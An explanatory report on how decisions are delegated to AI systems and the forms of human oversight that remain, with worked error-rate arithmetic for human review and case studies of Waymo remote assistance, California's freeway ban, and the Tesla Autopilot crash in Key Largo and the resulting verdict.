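# Decisions Already Handed to AI Systems and the Human Oversight That Remains

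## Which decisions are handed over, and the forms human oversight takes

Automation is much older than artificial intelligence. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines it as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. An autopilot holding a heading and a thermostat both fit that definition. AI systems have extended automation to work that people used to regard as a matter of judgement. Software now drives taxis, ranks the news, reads medical scans, decides insurance claims and writes other software. People still have a role in most of this work, ranging from signing every decision to reviewing a year's statistics.

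Delegation means letting a machine make, or strongly influence, a decision that a person would otherwise have made. A bank's software advises when it shows a loan officer a credit score, and acts when it rejects an online applicant within seconds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats recommending and executing as different responsibilities, because direct action changes the speed, scope and reversibility of the consequences and removes a chance to review them beforehand.

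An AI system that only gives advice can still determine the outcome, as when a loan officer follows a credit score every time. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision (Baum and Laux, *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, 2026). *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes a similar point about managers, using a distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when a manager approves every choice.

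*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation more broadly, to include a transfer of responsibility and accountability along with the task. That definition suits a contract between two firms better than it suits handing a task to software. A hospital that lets a program sort its scans is still accountable to its patients, and liability law determines who pays for a mistake.

### Seven cases

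Seven civilian uses of AI cover much of the range.

- Driverless taxis choose every turn, stop and lane change on public roads with nobody at the wheel.
- Driver assistance steers and brakes a car while the person at the wheel remains the responsible driver.
- Recommender systems, which rank items for each user by predicting how that user will respond, pick the news stories that appear in a feed.
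- Chatbots and AI search engines compose an answer to a question, where readers once had to choose among sources and weigh them.
- Medical imaging software marks suspected disease on scans or sorts the scans by urgency.
- Governments, insurers, lenders and employers use software to approve, refuse or rank people's claims and applications.
- AI agents, which are models that take actions through software tools over many steps, write programs, test them and sometimes put them into service.

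Most of these are single-task systems, which a developer has built and tested for one kind of decision. For example, the maker of a program that only looks for lung nodules can run it on scans with known diagnoses and count its mistakes. Chatbots and software agents run on general-purpose AI, a model that people can give many kinds of task, including ones its makers never tested. The same chatbot might translate a lease and interpret a blood test. Its error rate depends on which questions people ask and who asks them, which makes it harder to decide how much checking it needs.

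### Five forms of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to appoint and train the overseers. The five main forms of oversight differ chiefly in when a person can act.

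Under prior approval, a person must accept each machine decision before it takes effect. Under the consolidated text of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, users of certain biometric identification systems may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work.

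Live supervision means that a person watches the machine work and must step in when it makes a mistake. A driver whose car steers itself is in roughly the same position as a driving instructor with a second brake pedal, who may do nothing for an hour and then have a second or two to react.

Under help on request, a system works alone and requests human help when it is uncertain, as a self-service checkout calls staff when the weight in the bagging area does not match the scanned items. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes this arrangement for the company's driverless taxis. Remote staff respond to specific requests from the driving software, which can use or reject their advice, but they do not continuously monitor any car. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. This ratio is possible only because the cars seldom need help.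 The arrangement offers no protection against mistakes the software makes without registering uncertainty.

In an appeal, a person reviews a decision after someone affected by it objects, as when a motorist contests a parking fine. Most people never appeal, which keeps costs low for the organisation but means that many errors are missed. People don't appeal against errors in their own favour, and to challenge other errors they have to know that a decision exists, suspect that it is wrong and have the time to fight it.

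In an audit of outcomes, people check results in bulk, through statistics, incident reports or inspections, much as a hygiene inspector assesses a restaurant without checking every meal. For example, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on 5 November, and that a day later another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May. Its officials did not approve or veto individual lane changes. They could bar the service, which still carries more than half a million trips a week on surface streets, from a whole class of roads, but only after its cars had entered the work zones.

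### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Most discussion of oversight instead describes a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three sources: aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's interactions with a system help to train it. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that a typical definition, which requires human input "at some level", is so vague that it is practically meaningless.

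Baum and Laux offer the most usable repair, which is to ask what happens if the human does nothing. A human in the loop is a gate, because the process yields no effective decision without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is a switch, able to stop or change the output of a process that otherwise runs to completion. Baum and Laux place the boundary between gate and switch between levels 5 and 6 of the well-known scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. A distracted reviewer therefore causes a delay at level 5 but lets everything through at level 6.

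Applied to the five forms, the test gives the following result.

| Form | When a person acts | If nobody acts | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Before each decision takes effect | Nothing takes effect | In the loop |
| Live supervision | While the machine works | The machine's action stands | On the loop |
| Help on request | When the machine signals doubt | The machine waits or falls back on a default | In the loop for referred cases, if the machine must have an answer |
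| Appeal | After someone objects | The decision stands | No settled label |
| Audit of outcomes | After many decisions | The system carries on unchanged | On the loop, with a delay |

Appeals fit these labels badly because Baum and Laux's delayed kind of on-the-loop control aims at the system's future behaviour, whereas a successful appeal reverses one past decision. Audits could also be called "over the loop", the term *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. It recommends layering the arrangements by stakes, with case-by-case approval only above a certain value or for vulnerable people. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) ties the labels to risk and uses "on the loop" for the supervision of low-risk systems, which would exclude the driver of a self-steering car. Because usage varies, describing a system as having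 a human in the loop does not establish what that person can stop or when they can stop it.

An approval gate does not guarantee scrutiny either. Baum and Laux point out that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging any of them, is in the loop without overseeing anything. One cause of such rubber-stamping is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The European Commission text of the AI Act mentions this bias by name and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong output. But people do not always defer to the machine.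 In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), call workers' decisions corresponded more closely to the correct risk scores than to the miscalculated ones on their screens.

### What review does to the error rate

It seems obvious that a second look must help. A little arithmetic shows when it does. Suppose that a person reviews every case and that each case has only two possible answers, such as "pay" and "refuse", so that overturning a wrong decision always makes it right and overturning a right one always makes it wrong. The machine errs at rate e. The reviewer catches a share c of those errors and wrongly overturns a share w of the correct decisions. Two kinds of mistake survive: machine errors that the reviewer missed, e(1 − c), and correct decisions that the reviewer spoiled, (1 − e)w. Together they give

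final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose a machine is wrong 2% of the time, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but overturns 1% of its correct decisions. Out of 10,000 cases, the machine gets 200 wrong. The reviewer fixes 100 of those but also reverses 98 of the 9,800 correct decisions. That leaves 198 errors, or 1.98%, so reviewing all 10,000 cases reduces the number of errors by two.

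Review lowers the error rate only if the errors it repairs outnumber those it adds, that is, if ec is greater than (1 − e)w. Rearranged, the condition is

w < ec / (1 − e)

In the example the limit is about 1.02%, and the reviewer is only just within it. The limit gets stricter as machines make fewer errors. If the same reviewer checks a machine that errs in 20% of cases, the final error rate falls to 10.8%. If the machine errs in only 0.2% of cases, the reviewer raises the rate to about 1.1%, more than five times the machine's own rate.

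Formal models of review often leave out w. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), for example, deliberately assumes that reviewers are always right. Real reviewers may fall well short of that. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets of people deciding with AI advice. Its averages imply an e of 23%, a c of about 45% and a w of about 18%, which is above the break-even value of 13.5%. This is a rough calculation across very different tasks, but it implies that people's final answers were less accurate than the AI's own.

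Asking reviewers to be more suspicious may not help either. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking as a problem of signal detection, in which c is the hit rate and w the false-alarm rate. The checker's skill is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(c) − Φ⁻¹(w)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The reviewer in the example has a d′ of about 2.33. With the same skill and a more suspicious temper, that reviewer might catch 69% of errors and overturn 3.4% of correct decisions, and the final error rate would be 3.9%, nearly double the machine's. A more trusting reviewer of equal skill, who catches 31% and overturns 0.24%, would bring it down to 1.6%. When errors are rare, most of the cases that a suspicious reviewer can touch are correct ones.

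One option is for people to review fewer, carefully chosen cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a rating task on which an AI model was 87.7% accurate and individual people 75.1%. On the cases that the researchers set aside for people because the model's confidence was low, people were more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using human ratings for those cases and AI ratings for the rest worked better than using the AI alone. This is the simplest form of help on request, and it depends on the model's confidence being a fair guide to its accuracy.

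The formula also counts every mistake equally, which few organisations would accept, since a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary second scan. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) weights each kind of error by how serious it is, and uses AI models as the overseers. Showing them a detailed record of how the work was done cut missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of sound and flawed items, showing the record is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about fifteen times as serious as a false alarm.

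Reviewing also takes time, sometimes more than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) sets up a checking task, again for an AI reviewer, in which looking up one line of a financial statement takes 3 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. A full check takes 27 minutes, so it saves time only when the error rate exceeds 4.5%. At the 2% rate in the earlier example, it would lose time on average, even if the reviewer never missed an error or spoiled correct work.

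There are reasons to keep a person involved besides accuracy and time. Someone who has lost a disability benefit may want an official to explain why and to listen to facts missing from the file. A review that provides reasons and a hearing can be worthwhile even if the error rate stays at 1.98%.

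## Driverless taxis and the remote staff who help them

Remote staff and regulators both oversee driverless taxis. Most of the evidence on how well this works concerns Waymo, because it is the only US company that publishes its driverless mileage.

### Levels of automation and the safe stop

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where software can drive anywhere. The grades depend largely on who has to notice trouble and deal with it.

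| Level | What the automation does | What the person in the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Drive |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch constantly and be ready to take over |
| 3 | Drives in specified conditions | Stay in the driver's seat and take over on request |
| 4 | Drives in specified conditions and handles its own failures | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Nothing |

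Waymo's taxis are Level 4. The partly automated cars on general sale are Level 2, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Level 3 cars are very rare, and Level 5 cars do not yet exist.

A Level 4 system may drive only within its operating domain, which is the set of places, roads, weather and other conditions it is approved for. This permission is much narrower than a human driver's licence, which covers freeways and rain even if the driving test included neither. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the domain. A map Waymo filed with state regulators shows its Northern California service area, which the department enlarged on 21 November 2025. The department can also shrink a domain, for instance by removing a type of road.

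A Level 4 car has no driver to take over, so it has to cope with its own failures. Its fallback is a safe stop, usually at the roadside, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Stopping safely can be difficult. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for state legislators, describes a Pony.ai test car whose driving software shut down in 2021 because of tiny rounding errors. The car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors was funding. The taxi stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

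A driverless car that stops without hitting anything can still obstruct the road. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

### How a car gets help

Remote assistance is meant to get a car moving again before a pause turns into an obstruction. Several companies described how it works in letters to a US senator, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* summarises. A request usually goes like this:

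1. The driving software meets something that it cannot interpret or get past. It remains in charge of the car, which may already have stopped.
2. It sends a question to a remote centre, along with a view of the scene.
3. A member of staff answers the question or proposes what the car should do next.
4. The software accepts or rejects the reply. The robotaxi company Zoox, for example, told Markey that its cars would not act on guidance that conflicted with reality or posed a safety risk.
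5. If the connection fails or the reply takes too long, the car typically pulls over and waits.

At most companies, remote staff never steer or brake. California's rules call these workers remote assistants and distinguish them from remote drivers, who perform some or all of the driving in real time. Tesla allows both. It told Senator Ed Markey that its remote staff can take control of a robotaxi and drive it at up to 10 mph.

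Advice of this kind comes too late for emergencies. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old hurried into the road between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), shows that the remote agent began work after the collision, calling 911 and later giving the car directions to the kerb.

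### What the companies disclose

Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox in February 2026. All seven companies refused to say how often their staff step in.

Waymo's staffing puts a rough ceiling on how many questions from its cars the staff can answer. The company has about 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. If the whole fleet is on the road, each car can get 84 seconds of an agent's attention per hour. Assuming an average question takes 20 seconds to answer, the staff could handle about four questions per car per hour. The staffing ratio doesn't show how many they actually receive, which might be only one per car per day.

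One agent for 43 cars is enough only if the cars need help at different times. A power cut that knocks out traffic lights across a city leaves many of them needing help at once, even if each car rarely requests help on an ordinary day.

The companies were more forthcoming about signal delays. May Mobility reported that a signal takes 100 to 140 milliseconds on average to travel one way between car and staff, and 500 at worst. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the staff and 80 to return. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for its overseas staff, who make up half of its remote workforce.

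A car at 25 mph covers about 9 feet during a 250-millisecond delay. This matters most in remote driving, where the person steers by a picture that is already out of date. It matters little when the car is stationary and waiting for advice, since a person needs far longer than a quarter of a second to take in the scene. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, whose staff may drive remotely, gave no figure for its delay.

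Road rules differ between countries, so Markey's office also criticises Waymo for requiring its overseas staff to hold only a local driving licence. The companies generally respond to such worries by saying that the software makes the final decision, and all seven assured the senator that their cars would not follow dangerous advice.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a car followed advice it should have ignored. At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider, so the law required traffic on both sides to stop.

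An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car's software sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

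The software stopped where it should have and sent the right question to a person, who then overturned its correct decision. The car can reject bad advice, but that safeguard did not prevent the violation. It is probably weakest in situations like this, because the software requests help when its own evidence is inconclusive, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had given the agent an outdated picture. Waymo's overseas staffing cannot explain what happened, because the agent was in Michigan. A slow connection also looks unlikely, since the bus was already stopped with its signals on when the software sent the question. The NTSB account is preliminary and does not give a probable cause.

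Austin's school district had been reporting similar violations since the start of the school year. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry, and on 10 December Waymo notified the agency that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The Oltorf Street violation happened a month later. Two days after that, the district reported another, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

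The district had asked Waymo to suspend its service during school bus hours, and the company refused, according to Phil Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in its cars or used bus-tracking apps to keep them away from school buses. His rough estimate is that the cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school bus signals, though human drivers on Oltorf Street did not reliably obey them either. A fleet can have few crashes overall and still be poor at one uncommon task. Koopman adds that a person who broke the school bus rules dozens of times would probably have lost their licence.

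### The crash record

Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do. Figures from Waymo cover the 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. For every million miles, the cars were in 0.67 crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. The company's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77. The number of injury crashes avoided is the difference between the two rates multiplied by the distance:

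(3.77 − 0.67) × 271.3 = 3.10 × 271.3 ≈ 841

Waymo's cars had about 182 such crashes, 82% fewer than the approximately 1,023 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company reports a 95% reduction in crashes that caused serious injury or death, or 55 fewer crashes.

The human crash rate is an estimate, and how it is calculated affects the comparison. Robotaxi companies have to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury, but police records miss many injury crashes involving human drivers. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

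Another adjustment gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes than quiet ones. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but the company cannot adjust for time of day because it lacks hourly data on how far people drive.

Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers collide, both cars enter the human count, because each driver has had a crash and the total mileage includes both cars. Counting crashes for people but crashed vehicles for Waymo would make the human rate look much too low.

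The benchmark varies far more between cities than Waymo's own rate does.

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

San Francisco shows the largest reduction mainly because its human benchmark is so high. An error in that benchmark would therefore change the size of Waymo's advantage considerably, but only an enormous error would remove the advantage.

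Waymo has an interest in these results, and the method is based on its own research. Scientific journals have reviewed that research, and the company publishes data that outsiders can use to reproduce the figures. The IIHS study is more independent. It used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

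The results varied by city. The overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. The study also had to rely on mileage figures that Waymo supplied.

Neither analysis shows whether the cars prevent deaths. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year over some 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, one would expect three or four deaths in 271.3 million miles, too few to clearly distinguish a real difference from chance.

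The average driver may also not be the right comparison, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Passengers who choose a Waymo over a taxi with a sober professional driver may reduce their risk by less than 82%, but Waymo says there are no public data for calculating a taxi benchmark. The age of human-driven cars seems to matter little. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that the driverless cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models.

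No comparable crash rate is available for Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla has to report crashes to NHTSA, but federal rules do not require it to report how many miles its cars have driven or how many of those miles had a human driver. IIHS concludes that crash rates cannot be known for any company except Waymo. A raw count of Tesla's crashes would mean little, because a small fleet can have few crashes and still be dangerous, and a supervisor on board prevents some of the crashes that the software would otherwise cause. The safety record of "Full Self-Driving", Tesla's driver assistance for private cars, cannot replace the missing data because that system requires constant human supervision.

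### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, because its cars have driven too few miles on them. The company began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The following spring, its cars repeatedly drove into roadworks.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's own account of 13 cases in which its cars entered construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

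Waymo suspended freeway driving on 19 May and then recalled 3,871 vehicles. This was the fleet's sixth recall, according to *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (Parks). An earlier one that month concerned cars driving onto flooded roads. By 29 June, all the vehicles had new software that improved recognition of construction zones and slowed cars when it detected that they might be in one. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but press reports put the return about a month later. On 29 July, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) described it as just beginning.

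Remote staff had little chance of preventing the mistakes in Phoenix, because the cars did not recognise the closure signs and so did not request help. Waymo's remedy included more remote assistance, but only for cars that had already entered a construction zone.

The two incidents that led to California's order of 11 November showed that the update had not solved the problem. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, one occurred at a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and the other during a police traffic break on Interstate 280, where an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo car to slow it down. The order became public on 17 November, when Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reported that the DMV considered the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo called the episodes "largely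 isolated incidents" and said that nobody had been hurt on Route 101, but it has not published a freeway crash rate that would help readers judge that description.

Waymo suspended driverless freeway trips nationwide, although the DMV's authority ends at the state line. The company had offered these trips in five of the 13 areas where it operates: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which amounts to a return to live supervision.

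To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable. Both the ban and the nationwide pause were still in force on 19 November, when *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) described the conditions. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Nusca that the public expects automated cars to be "magnitudes safer" than people. Reimer thinks companies could earn more trust by being open about the technology's limitations.

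### California's rules

A ban confined to freeways is a fairly new kind of penalty. Under California's 2018 rules, the DMV could suspend or revoke a company's permit but could not formally impose a milder penalty, so in August 2023, when Cruise's taxis were blocking emergency crews and freezing at junctions, it had to persuade the company to halve its fleet. The department revoked Cruise's permit after the pedestrian accident that October, amid claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before it showed the pedestrian being dragged. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and its robotaxi service closed.

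On 28 April 2026, the California DMV announced a wider choice of penalties in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The department can now limit a fleet's size, speed, hours or location, ban it from certain roads or from driving in certain weather, or require a test driver on board. A company can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the fault.

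The rules also require a company to test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for a deployment permit, which it needs to run a commercial service. Each testing stage must cover at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Testing over these distances can reveal a clearly incapable system, but it cannot establish that a car is safe. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or an average of 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A car no better than a typical human driver would therefore complete a 50,000-mile stage without an injury crash about five times in six.

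Companies must prove safety mainly through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to operate. They submit a description of the case and its evidence rather than all their technical material. The California DMV may bring in outside experts to review the submission, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The department keeps a good deal of discretion. It must be satisfied that a service poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define, according to Inside Global Tech.

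Remote staff now need training and a valid driving licence, and must be able to immobilise a car and follow instructions from emergency crews. Foreign licences count as valid, so Waymo can continue to use its overseas staff. The department had planned to issue an individual permit to every remote assistant, but dropped the idea after companies objected that assistants do not drive. It kept the permits for remote drivers. The distinction between assisting and driving looks less clear after the Oltorf Street incident, in which a remote assistant's one-word answer was enough to send a car past a school bus.

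Emergency crews must be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds. Local officials can also declare an area off limits during an emergency, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it.

If a driverless car breaks a traffic law, a police officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer judged the driving dangerous. The California Assembly briefing identifies two weaknesses. The notices carry no set penalty, whereas a human driver would face a fine and, after enough violations, the loss of their licence. The police also do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the manufacturer to forward the notices.

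Companies must also report crashes, miles driven, certain system failures and immobilisations. The mileage data should allow researchers to calculate crash rates in California for companies other than Waymo. An immobilisation counts only if a car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. A car that stops, receives advice and drives on fits none of these categories. The new rules therefore do not require companies to report how often driverless cars need human help, a figure that all seven companies withheld from Markey.

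## Cars that steer themselves while the driver must watch

Driver assistance is far more common than driverless taxis. Waymo has a few thousand cars, while about 2.9 million Teslas have the company's most capable driver assistance, according to an estimate in NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025).

Tesla has sold two such systems, both Level 2. Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in the centre of its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can also change lanes and make turns. With either system, the driver must watch the road and judge when the system is suitable to use.

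Supervising the car in real time is harder than it sounds because the driver has only seconds to catch mistakes that the software makes without warning.

At 70 mph a car covers about 103 feet every second. US road designers commonly allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to notice a hazard and start braking, and in that time the car travels 257 feet. Hard braking on a dry road adds roughly 235 feet, so the car stops after about 490. If the driver needs 4 seconds because he or she first has to look up from a phone, the car stops after about 645 feet, some ten car lengths farther.

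### How cars check attention

Carmakers use several checks to keep drivers watching, and each has gaps.

| Check | What triggers it | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering-wheel sensor | No force from a hand on the wheel | A driver with one hand on the wheel and eyes on a phone |
| Cabin camera | Head or eyes turned away from the road | A driver who faces the road but is thinking about something else |
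| Lights and chimes | A failed sensor or camera check | A driver who nudges the wheel to silence them |
| Lockout | Several ignored warnings | A driver who restarts the system |

George McGee, a Florida driver, got past most of these. His 2019 Model S checked for hands on the wheel but did not monitor him with a camera. In three months of ownership he received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, many of them less than ten minutes apart, according to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

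NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot's controls did too little to keep drivers attentive, while the system's strong command of the car encouraged them to trust it. Tesla responded with a recall in 2023. NHTSA then counted 20 crashes after the recall and opened a new investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. Other companies also had weak safeguards. In 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems and found 11 poor, including both of Tesla's.

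Better sensors help only if the company wants drivers to keep watching. In late 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that an FSD update allowed texting in some driving situations, according to EVMagz. A driver reading a message cannot also watch for the software's mistakes.

### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo. The system limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. Autosteer stayed on, and the dashboard displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake.

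Then the driver dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car did not sound an alarm or brake. It ran the stop sign at a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, the car would have taken 11 seconds to cover that distance, ample time for someone watching the road. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 150 feet away. A driver taking the standard 2.5 seconds to respond to that alert would have hit the Tahoe before braking.

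### What each side argued

Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. She let them argue that the design was defective and the warnings inadequate, and that Tesla should pay punitive damages. She wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had shown "reckless disregard of human life" (Fortune, 2025).

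The plaintiffs pointed to three features that the car lacked:

- a geographic limit to stop drivers using Autopilot on roads like Card Sound Road
- a camera to check that the driver was watching
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

Their first point was perhaps the strongest, because Tesla's manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee switch it on anyway.

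They also blamed Tesla's marketing. One company video stated that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Musk predicted that human intervention would make driving less safe by the following year at the latest.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash because he was speeding, had overridden the cruise control and wasn't looking. Tesla said that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the collision, and that the plaintiffs' experts never identified a comparable model with all three features. However, some of those features were already available in Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, which had a camera facing the driver and worked only on mapped highways.

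McGee's testimony helped both sides. He accepted that driving safely was his job even with Autopilot on, and that the car would not stop for signs. But he said he had believed it would brake for a parked car. There was no evidence that he had seen the video or heard Musk's claims, though he had probably watched other videos about the car online.

Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, testified that McGee was complacent and confused about what Autopilot could do, but conceded that she had no scientific study showing that the name confused drivers. A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Even that small share would be a lot of people across a large fleet.

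### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It put compensation at $129 million in total, of which Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought its total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

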